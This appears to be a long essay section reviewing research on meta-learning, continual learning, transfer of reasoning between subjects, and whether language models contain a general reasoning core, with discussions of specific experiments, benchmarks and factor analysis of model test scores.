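Some of the methods that transformers learn this way are recognizable. In one common test, each output is a weighted sum of several input numbers plus some random noise, and each task has its own hidden weights. The transformer sees a few examples and has to predict the next output. According to Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, earlier research found that transformers trained on an endless supply of such tasks learn to perform ridge regression, a standard statistical method. With only one input number, ridge regression estimates the hidden weight as

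w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

where x is the input, y is the output and σ² is the variance of the noise (this version assumes that hidden weights vary around zero with a variance of 1). If σ² is 0.25 and the only example has x = 1 and y = 2, the estimate is 2/1.25 = 1.6. It is lower than 2 because noise probably accounts for part of the output.

Similar predictions don't prove that the transformer goes through the same steps. Other researchers had worked out weights that would let a transformer do gradient descent within its activations, but in 2023 it wasn't clear whether trained transformers had such weights.

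Raventós and colleagues limited the number of different tasks in training, which gave the transformer two ways to do well. It could compare the examples with each task it had seen, or it could use ridge regression, which also works on new tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, it used the first method and performed poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression.

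The transformer's behavior changed between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Below that range, more data from the same tasks made it more specialized. More data brought it closer to ridge regression when the number of tasks was above that range, although specializing in the training tasks would have given a lower training error. So a large dataset isn't enough if it contains too few tasks.

A limited number of tasks can therefore teach a method that works on infinitely many others. When the researchers raised the number of hidden weights per task from 8 to 32, the turning point rose only about fourfold, though the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. But every test task was a weighted sum with the same kind of noise. The transformer had learned how to learn one kind of relationship, and the experiment is no evidence that it could learn a curve.

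### Agents that learn by trial and error

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried this approach in a much richer setting in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. A task might have a hidden rule that turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory until it moves on to another task.

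With its weights fixed, AdA improved over repeated attempts on more than 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks. It tried different combinations of objects and, after finding a solution, carried it out more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players.

One task that people could solve but AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger agents. Continually selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard worked much better than choosing them at random.

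### A learning rule discovered by machine

AdA still trained with a human-designed learning rule, which determined how the agent changed its weights in response to its experience and rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether machines could find alternatives to basic parts of such rules, such as estimating future reward.

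Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented a machine-discovered learning rule in *disco rl*, which they also reported in *Nature*. The rule is a neural network. In the inner loop, a large population of agents learns with this rule, each agent in its own environment. The outer loop adjusts the rule to improve their performance. Each agent also makes some predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance, and the outer loop determines how they are used. Some of these predictions came to identify upcoming events such as large rewards.

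The researchers developed one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It successfully trained new agents in environments it had never seen, some with very different observations and actions. Discovering the rule on a larger and more varied set of environments made it stronger. Each new agent still has to learn its own environment, so this is good evidence that a way of learning can transfer even when no knowledge of the environment does. But all the tests were in simulated environments that supply a reward, and a rule stored as a neural network may be too long to write down.

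### Learning from experiments

A scientist runs a similar inner loop when she uses the result of one experiment to design the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently language models do this on eight new AI research tasks, including selecting training data and modeling human preferences. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model can use 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a specialized AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

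Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is roughly like getting as far in 17 hours as the best expert got in 40. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

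Newer models also keep learning for longer. Claude Fable 5.1 could still improve its result after 30 hours in 43 percent of its runs, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5. But the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the scientific literature, either in these or in the experts' submissions.

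TasteVal is strong evidence that current models can learn efficiently from experiments. But every task comes from AI research, so the results can't distinguish a general skill at experimenting from knowledge of that field. Efficiency also often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. A single general skill should produce more even results, though differences between the experts on each task may explain part of the variation.

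The models also depended on clear feedback. On four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method and withheld scores. The efficiency of the two models they tested, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5, roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop.

### Keeping what was learned

Opus 5.5's weights didn't change during its 40 hours of experiments, so whatever it learned disappears with the context unless it saves notes or someone trains it on the results. AdA likewise starts each new task with an empty memory. In-context learning is fast, but by itself it can't build up experience the way a person does over a career.

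Notes can preserve facts and plans, as GPT-6 Astra's did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but they take up space in the context, and the model must reread them each time. The alternative is to keep updating the weights, which researchers call continual learning. Its best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages skills the network already had. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more, and tries to limit forgetting by mixing earlier experiences with new ones during training.

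Training a model on new text doesn't always make it forget what it learned before. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models further on text from after their original training data ended. The models learned new facts, though the Llama models gained little. Five of the six also became more accurate on questions about the earlier period. This may be because new text repeats many old facts, so training on it also reinforces what the model already knows.

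Narrower training is harder to add to what a model already knows. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning switched off. The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then to answer biology questions. One method left the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions. It improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40 percent, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Another method, which changed the weights but kept the model close to its previous version, was the only one to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

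The same cautious method did badly when facts changed. As the model learned from successive versions of Wikipedia, its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning handled these updates better than the other methods that change the weights, but it did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was mostly noise. On that task, the cautious method became more accurate about future years.

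No method was best at everything, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that continual learning isn't a single capability. That is only weak evidence for the ensemble view, because a larger model might be able to choose the right method for each situation. Deciding which beliefs to revise also takes domain knowledge, such as knowing that a company's chief executive can change but its founding year can't.

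### A core, or a wider training distribution

The advantage of learning to learn over every other candidate is that it might produce them. Reinforcement learning produced the planner inside the Sokoban network, and training on 100,000 invented languages produced a transformer that could combine new words. The outer loop is also short. MAML's takes one line, and the loop that trains a network to learn in context takes four steps.

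However, a process that produces a reasoning procedure isn't necessarily part of the reasoning. Evolution produced human intelligence, but people don't reason by natural selection. After training, a model has only what the outer loop left in its weights. That could be one general method or thousands of narrow ones, and we can't tell which from the fact that the loop has a short description.

Skeptics can reply that meta-learning only moves domain knowledge into the choice of training tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a fast learner must rely on assumptions that suit its tasks. The network trained on coins that landed heads either 90 or 10 percent of the time learned quickly because its training ruled out every other bias, and AdA couldn't use a tool in a way it had hardly ever seen.

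I think the skeptics are right that the knowledge has to come from somewhere, but they understate what the outer loop does. Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of thousands of tasks, and it could then learn any number of others because it had picked up something they all shared. Storing that one regularity can take far less space than storing the tasks. Disco57 generalized further, since what it learned from Atari games was still useful in quite different environments.

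Assumptions also vary in how widely they apply. "Every coin has a fixed bias" covers more cases than "the bias is 90 or 10 percent", but it helps less with any particular coin. A learner that handles many subjects needs assumptions that hold in subjects as different as organic chemistry and contract law but are specific enough to make learning in each much faster. If few such assumptions exist, the outer loop will need training tasks from every subject, and the learner will have to store more about each subject.

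## Does training in one subject improve reasoning in others?

If some assumptions hold in both organic chemistry and contract law, training a model in one should make it better at the other. Researchers test for this with transfer experiments, in which they train a model on one subject, then compare its performance on a second subject with that of a copy without that training.

### What a gain can mean

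Uneven gains across subjects are compatible with a shared reasoning skill, because questions differ in how much reasoning they require. Suppose a science question requires one fact, which a model recalls 60 percent of the time, and some reasoning, which it gets right 70 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the model answers 42 percent of these questions correctly. Practice in mathematics that raises the reasoning figure to 90 percent would raise the science score to 54 percent, without teaching the model any science. The same practice would help very little on medical questions that require an obscure fact and almost no reasoning.

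A model can also improve in the second subject without having learned a shared skill:

- The subjects may overlap in content, as physics and algebra do.
- The model may have learned to state its answer in the form that the scoring program expects.
- It may write longer answers, which give it more steps of computation on any problem.
- It may have had the ability all along, and almost any further training would have brought it out.

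Formatting alone can account for most of a large gain in test scores. In *D-CoT*, Ubukata (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 5,000 examples from fields such as supply-chain logistics and office politics, then tested it on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard four-choice science questions. Its score rose from 43.0 to 52.8 percent. But the original model gave no readable answer to 30.9 percent of the questions, while the trained model missed only 4.2 percent this way. When Ubukata gave each missing answer the 25 percent credit expected from a random guess, the gain shrank from 9.8 points to 3.1. The real gain may be even smaller, because the original model got 62 percent of the questions it answered right and the trained one 55 percent. That comparison probably favors the original model, though, since the questions it failed to finish were probably harder than the rest.

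*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast within mathematics. Reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition problems from 13 to 65 percent, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose only from 83 to 88 percent. Although GSM8K left less room for improvement, it is the better guide to how much the model's reasoning improved, because the original model already wrote its answers in the right form on that test.

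### Practice without subject matter

Researchers can rule out shared content by training on data that has no subject matter. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences of 12 × 12 grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Each cell had ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights determined its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbors. Every sequence had its own rule, so the transformer could predict the next grid well only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones.

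The researchers trained transformers with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of this data. They then reset the layers that translate between tokens and internal values and trained the models on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

The head start lowered perplexity by up to about 6 percent in the main tests, and the models reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast as models without it. It also beat a head start on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much data. It isn't clear how the benefit changes with model size. On one collection of web text it was 8.6 percent for the smallest model and 5.8 percent for the largest, but on another it grew from 4 percent at 1.6 billion weights to 6 percent at 3 billion.

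The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. With 32 attempts at each GSM8K problem, the share the model solved at least once rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On programming problems, the researchers found no significant gain. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, the score with four attempts rose more, from 25.9 to 36.5 percent.

Most of the benefit depended on the attention layers, since resetting them after the automata stage hurt performance most. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets a model look up what came next last time. This is useful in almost any kind of sequence, and after the automata stage the models had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained models. But code benefited most from fairly regular automata, while mathematics and web text benefited most from more complex ones. If the automata had taught only one general skill,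 the same data should have worked best for all three.

Bloem had earlier found that output from random neural networks could also speed up later training. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, got similar results with data generated by very simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or combining two lists without duplicates. After training on about two million tokens of this data, a model needed 55 percent of the usual amount of web text, or 67 percent of the usual amount of code, to reach the same performance. With about ten million tokens, it needed 86 percent of the usual mathematics data.

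In their tests on small models, practice with nested brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10 to 98 percent, while practice with Rule 110 helped with addition. When the researchers shuffled the training sequences, keeping the same symbols but destroying their order, the benefit disappeared. Learning to remove duplicates from lists, however, lowered a model's accuracy on sums with the digits written backward from 76 to 45 percent. The models seem to have picked up several small skills that suit different tasks, rather than one skill that suits them all.

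The two groups also disagree about which layers matter. Lee and colleagues found that keeping the non-attention layers made the models worse at web text. Jiang and colleagues found that the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, helped more with natural language than the attention layers, while attention mattered more for pure code.

A head start may also matter less after long training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of formal proofs, built from 247 rules of logic, and then on more than 100 billion tokens of text. Its final perplexity was only 1 percent lower than a text-only model's. However, it averaged 87.4 percent on 17 tests of skills such as forming words and understanding a passage, compared with 77.3 percent for the text-only model. A model that began with data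 like Jiang and colleagues' scored 76.8 percent, so its head start brought no lasting gain in these skills.

The 17 tests may make the proofs look somewhat more useful than they are, because the researchers kept only tests on which at least one model with a head start reached 80 percent. The small effect on perplexity is also hard to compare with Lee and colleagues' result. Their largest model also trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, but it had 12 times as many weights, so it was probably further from the limit of what it could learn.

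### Training on one kind of reasoning

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, gave models practice in three kinds of reasoning, using problems with no real-world content:

- For deduction, the model found truth values that satisfied a logical formula.
- For induction, it continued a sequence of numbers.
- For abduction, or reasoning back from a conclusion to what would explain it, it worked out which facts would make a goal true.

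The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, learned by imitating worked solutions from larger models. The researchers then tested them on five sets of realistic problems, including detective puzzles and fact-checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Another language model compared their answers with the correct ones, so an answer in the wrong format could still count as correct.

The largest gain was 14.6 percentage points, when practice in abduction raised one version of Llama from 48.6 to 63.2 percent at judging reasons for interpreting an ambiguous sentence a certain way. The researchers tested 64 trained versions of the models on five sets of problems each, so this was the best of 320 results and is a poor guide to the typical effect.

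The average gains were much smaller. When the worked solutions came from Llama-3.3-70B, the best training on deduction raised Llama's average on the realistic problems from 55.4 to 58.7 percent and Qwen's from 68.4 to 70.1 percent. Of the 32 versions trained on those solutions, 17 had a lower average than the original model. All 16 Llama versions got worse at the detective puzzles. On the test that produced the 14.6-point gain, one version of Llama trained on deduction fell from 48.6 to 20.9 percent.

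The effects of training also differed among the three kinds of reasoning. In one comparison, training in deduction raised Qwen's score on number sequences from 67 to 73 percent but left its abduction score at about 35 percent. Training in abduction lowered its deduction and number-sequence scores by about five points each. Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best. But they used only one type of problem for each kind of reasoning, so the formula puzzles they used for deduction may have been better training material.

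In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) divide reasoning differently, into five skills: calculation, simulating a process, listing every possible case, retrieving facts and checking for errors. They tested models trained only on mathematics, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Imitation had very uneven effects. It roughly tripled a 4-billion-weight model's score for checking but lowered its scores for simulation and listing cases. Reinforcement learning produced more even results across the five skills, in physics as well as mathematics. Neither method helped much with tasks that require little reasoning.

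Imitation raised one of the five skills while lowering others, which suggests that they are not a single skill. The checking score needs some caution, though, because a model got credit only for checks it mentioned explicitly. A model that had merely picked up the habit of writing "wait" from its examples would have had an advantage.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two training methods on Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

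| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

With reinforcement learning, the model gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but fewer than 3 in medicine. This is what one would expect if training in mathematics had improved the model's reasoning and medicine depended mostly on facts. The model's use of connectives such as "but" and "so" changed most, which also suggests that it had learned something about structuring an argument. Imitation made the model almost as good at mathematics but worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. Most of the more than 20 other reasoning models examined had failed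 to carry their gains in mathematics over to other subjects, though those trained by reinforcement learning did better.

The large gain in planning probably has a cause other than better reasoning. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate short solutions. This hardly improved its score on the 2024 AIME (from 13 to 16 percent), but its planning score rose to 69.3 percent, the highest of all. The original model may already have been able to solve many of the planning problems but failed to give its answers in the required form.

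In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from one subject, and tested every copy on all four subjects. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzle problems came in 36 types. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
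|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training a model on logic problems about liars raises its mathematics scores almost as much as training it on mathematics does. Yang and colleagues think the model had probably already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that reinforcement learning on any subject brought this knowledge out rather than teaching it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments in which reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Higher mathematics scores are therefore weak evidence of transfer between subjects, since they go up whatever the model practices.

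The science gains are also doubtful because better answer formatting could account for all of them. The test has four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The model started at 8 to 11 percent and was still below that level after training, at 19.6 percent with mathematics and 21.5 percent with logic.

Logic and puzzles are a fairer test, because the model seems to have had little earlier training on such problems. Training on the other subjects raised those scores by 2 to 13 points, compared with 77 and 27 points from training on them directly. Some of what the model learned seems to have carried over, but most of it was specific to the kind of problem.

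Later training can also undo earlier gains. A copy trained on science alone scored 38.3 percent in science, but after further training on mathematics it scored 25.4 percent. It was also worse at mathematics than a copy trained on mathematics alone. A copy trained on mathematics first and science second did slightly better in each subject than the copy trained on that subject alone. If the model used mainly the same procedure for both subjects, the order should not have mattered this much.

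*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that the benefit to other subjects varies sharply with the training subject. It proposes choosing training problems partly by how much they help in other subjects.

A model can also receive examples from another subject in its prompt, without any training. In *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models worked mathematics examples before logic problems, and worked logic examples before mathematics problems. They chose examples that produced similar activity inside the model. Average scores rose by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Mathematics examples raised scores on one logic test by up to 7 points, but logic examples helped little with mathematics.

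None of these experiments measured legal reasoning separately, so they don't show whether training in mathematics helps a model interpret a contract. The closest comparison is medicine, which also depends on a large body of specialized knowledge, and the gain there was small.

### Far transfer in people

Psychologists have had trouble finding far transfer, their term for improvement in a subject distant from the one trained. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on whether training in chess, music or working memory makes people better at school subjects or reasoning in general. The benefits were small on average, and they shrank toward zero in studies that gave the comparison group another engaging activity. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from extra attention or higher expectations, which can mislead researchers just as better formatting does with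 language models.

Broader training may have a larger effect. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that an additional year of education raises intelligence-test scores by about one to five points. The gain is well established, but psychologists disagree about whether it reflects better reasoning in general or a collection of more specific skills.

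People in these studies also started with years of practice at reasoning, so a few months of chess may have added little. A transformer with random weights has had no such practice, which could explain why training on meaningless grids helps at the start, while training on mathematics does little to improve an already trained model's performance on logic puzzles.

### What transfers, and at what size

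Finding and reusing earlier items in a sequence is the basic skill with the clearest evidence of transfer. It developed from data with no subject matter, and it probably contributed to the gains in text, code and mathematics in models of up to 3 billion weights. A better way of working through problems may also transfer, because it is the most likely reason the 14-billion-weight model improved in science and programming after practicing only mathematics. Skill at one type of logic problem or puzzle transferred much less, at least in models of 4 billion weights.

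These models are all far smaller than the best current ones, which are trained with reinforcement learning on many subjects at once. A developer could run the same experiment on a frontier model by leaving one subject out of its reinforcement learning. But the model's original training text would still have covered that subject, so the developer would need to find out whether reinforcement learning on the other subjects had taught the model something new or only brought out what it had already learned.

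## Is there one shared core inside today's models?

Practice in one subject may help in another because both use the same parts of the network. Researchers can check this more directly by removing or strengthening parts of a trained model and seeing which abilities change. They can also compare the test scores of many models, or try to build a small model that reasons well but knows little.

### Removing the weights that few texts use

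*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, meant to stop it from reciting passages of its training text. The method uses curvature, which is how sharply a model's errors increase as its weights move in a given direction. If a model has memorized a passage word for word, a small change to its weights in the wrong direction ruins the recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high. But each memorized passage depends on a different direction.

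Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, and each has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the other passages' directions. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of those directions is 0.1. If every passage also has a curvature of 5 in one shared direction, the average there is 5. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts widely used ones at the top and those used by only one passage near the bottom.

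The researchers estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text, then removed the low-curvature components from parts of three of the model's 32 layers. The model completed 99.9 percent of a set of memorized passages exactly before the edit and 3.4 percent afterward. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general damage. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

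| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 percent |
| Factual questions with a source text provided | 93–99 percent |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 percent |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 percent |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 percent |

The edit removed facts and left the model's logic intact, but it hurt arithmetic more than recall. That doesn't fit a clean split between knowledge and reasoning, because a short rule covers every sum and applying it takes no knowledge of the world. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

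This result makes sense if OLMo does arithmetic as Llama3-8B does, with many separate rules for ranges and remainders, because each rule would apply to relatively few sums. Merullo and colleagues also allow for the opposite explanation, that the removed directions held a precise method the model seldom uses.

After the edit, accuracy hardly changed for factual relations that are common in text, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78 percent for the names of companies' chief executives. The edit seems to have separated what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, and both groups can include knowledge as well as reasoning.

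The survival of logical reasoning is also weaker evidence for a core than it looks. The edit did not change the attention layers, so it may have missed the parts that logic depends on. Even if logic does rely on widely used weights, those weights could hold one mechanism or many.

Scores based on final answers can mislead, too. The original model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as true, while the edited model correctly answered false. The paper presents this as improved reasoning. But the edited model grouped the terms incorrectly and also wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. It got the right answer only because its last step was "and False", which gives false whatever comes before it.

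### Components that carry over between subjects

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, searched for reasoning components by working backward from correct answers to estimate how much each part of a model's internal activity contributed to them over the whole written solution. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, switching off the highest-ranked components cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.0 to 28.8 percent, while switching off random components cut it only to 59.8 percent. Neither change had much effect on a test of ordinary requests.

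The researchers then took the components they had found using mathematics problems, strengthened them, and tested the model on programming. It solved about 35 of 164 problems (21.3 percent), up from about 19 (11.6 percent). This is fairly good evidence that the model uses some of the same components for both subjects. The evidence for commonsense questions is much weaker. Strengthening components found using programming problems raised the score on these questions from 21.1 to 22.7 percent, but each question has five options, so both scores are barely better than guessing.

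The components also do different things. One is most active during calculations, another when the model plans its first step, and another when it states its answer. Stating an answer clearly is useful in every subject, so a component can carry over between subjects without doing any reasoning.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for something shared across 25 tasks, from arithmetic to detecting sarcasm. They recorded a model's internal state at each token of its chain of thought, inserted each state into a second run where the model had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was now correct. For each task, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a state alone whether inserting it will help.

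A probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of the 600 possible pairs, in both models tested, but the margin was often small. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe given one state that helped and one that didn't ranked them correctly 84 percent of the time on its own task, 71 percent on other tasks of the same type, and 65 percent on tasks of a different type. Guessing would give 50 percent. Probes transferred least well to and from arithmetic, with averages between 55 and 63 percent.

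The probes may have detected something less interesting than a shared way of reasoning, such as a general sign that the model had nearly finished. A state from late in a chain is more likely to contain the answer, so this sign could help the probes on almost any task.

For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas also calculated a direction from the internal states that had helped and those that hadn't, then turned the model's state toward it before the model answered. This raised Llama's average accuracy on direct answers from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for a full chain of thought. The comparison favors their method, because they needed the right answers to calculate the directions. When they used one average direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46 percent. If a single internal setting switched on good reasoning, the average direction should have raised accuracy.

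### One strong factor in test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains this. The table shows correlations between four tests, made up to fit his idea perfectly.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
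| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that would produce such a table. Here one is enough. If vocabulary scores correlate 0.9 with the hidden factor, arithmetic 0.8, puzzles 0.7 and memory 0.6, then multiplying any two of these numbers gives the correlation between those two tests (for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The factor accounts for about 58 percent of the variation in scores. For real tests, a similar calculation usually gives 40 to 60 percent.

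Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can appear without any general factor. A mind might have 1,000 small, independent abilities, with each test drawing on a random selection of them. If vocabulary uses 810, arithmetic 640, puzzles 490 and memory 360, then vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 518, which gives a correlation of 518/√(810 × 640), or 0.72. The other pairs also match the table, so scores alone can't show whether a mind has one general ability or many small ones.

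Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out separate but help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes it easier to follow an argument. Over the years, these abilities become correlated across children. Something similar could happen when a language model trains on many subjects at once.

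A single factor explains more of the variation in test performance among language models than among people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

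Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others partly because of how developers make them. A company that spends more on training usually gets a model that is better at everything, even if each ability depends on separate machinery. When Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, the main factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks across 4,395 models, which fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for the number of weights. Size explains some of the pattern but not most of it. The adjustment didn't cover the amount or quality of training data, which could explain more.

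Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward. This is very little evidence of a decline, because the later group contains only four models. With so few, the main factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

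Factor analysis has a more basic limitation, because it describes differences between models. If every model contained exactly the same core, the core would produce no differences in their scores, so the analysis would miss it.

### Failures on easy questions

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers can measure how general a model is without assuming that its generality comes from one underlying ability. It recommends looking at how the model's success rate changes as tasks get harder. By this measure, a model that fails only the hardest tasks is more general than one with the same average score that fails some trivial ones.

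The best current models still fail some trivial tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family.

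Inconsistency of this kind isn't strong evidence against a core. A model that answers a question correctly on some tries has the ability it needs but doesn't use it reliably. The kinds of question that models got wrong are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

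The 73 percent figure partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues built the test. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong, and the share of errors also depends on how many visual questions the test contains. These failures still help explain why the general factor looks so strong, because none of Krakauer's five benchmarks uses images. Tests with more visual tasks might well produce a weaker factor, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and still miscount the mugs in a picture.

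### Building the core by itself

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, proposed in June 2025 that developers aim for a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. It wouldn't remember when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognize the name and could look up the date. In an interview that October, Karpathy suggested that even a billion weights might eventually be enough. He also thinks models sometimes rely too much on what they have memorized, so losing some of it could improve them.

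A core of a billion weights would take up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That is small compared with today's largest models, but far larger than the core of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which fit into about 4,700 words of memory.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, suggest a way to build something similar. They argue that learning to predict text ties a model's reasoning to the material it learned from. To support this, they asked models to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules included in the prompt. In one language, the best model, OpenAI's o1, could usually write a program to print a two-letter word, but it wrote a correct program to sort five items only 1 percent of the time. The models tested date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

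Han and colleagues propose training a reasoning network first with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, and introducing ordinary language later. The network would learn to read from and write to a separate memory that stores knowledge. It would see only a little text at a time, so it would have fewer chance patterns to learn.

Their experiments test only small parts of this plan. On a 9-by-9 Go board, a network trained entirely by reinforcement learning played against networks that had imitated experts and then received reinforcement learning that kept them close to their original style of play. The network that had not imitated experts won 66 percent of its games when that restriction was loose and 92 percent when it was tight. The researchers expect the difference to disappear with no restriction and unlimited training. Go is also a single domain, so the result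 doesn't show that the method produces general reasoning.

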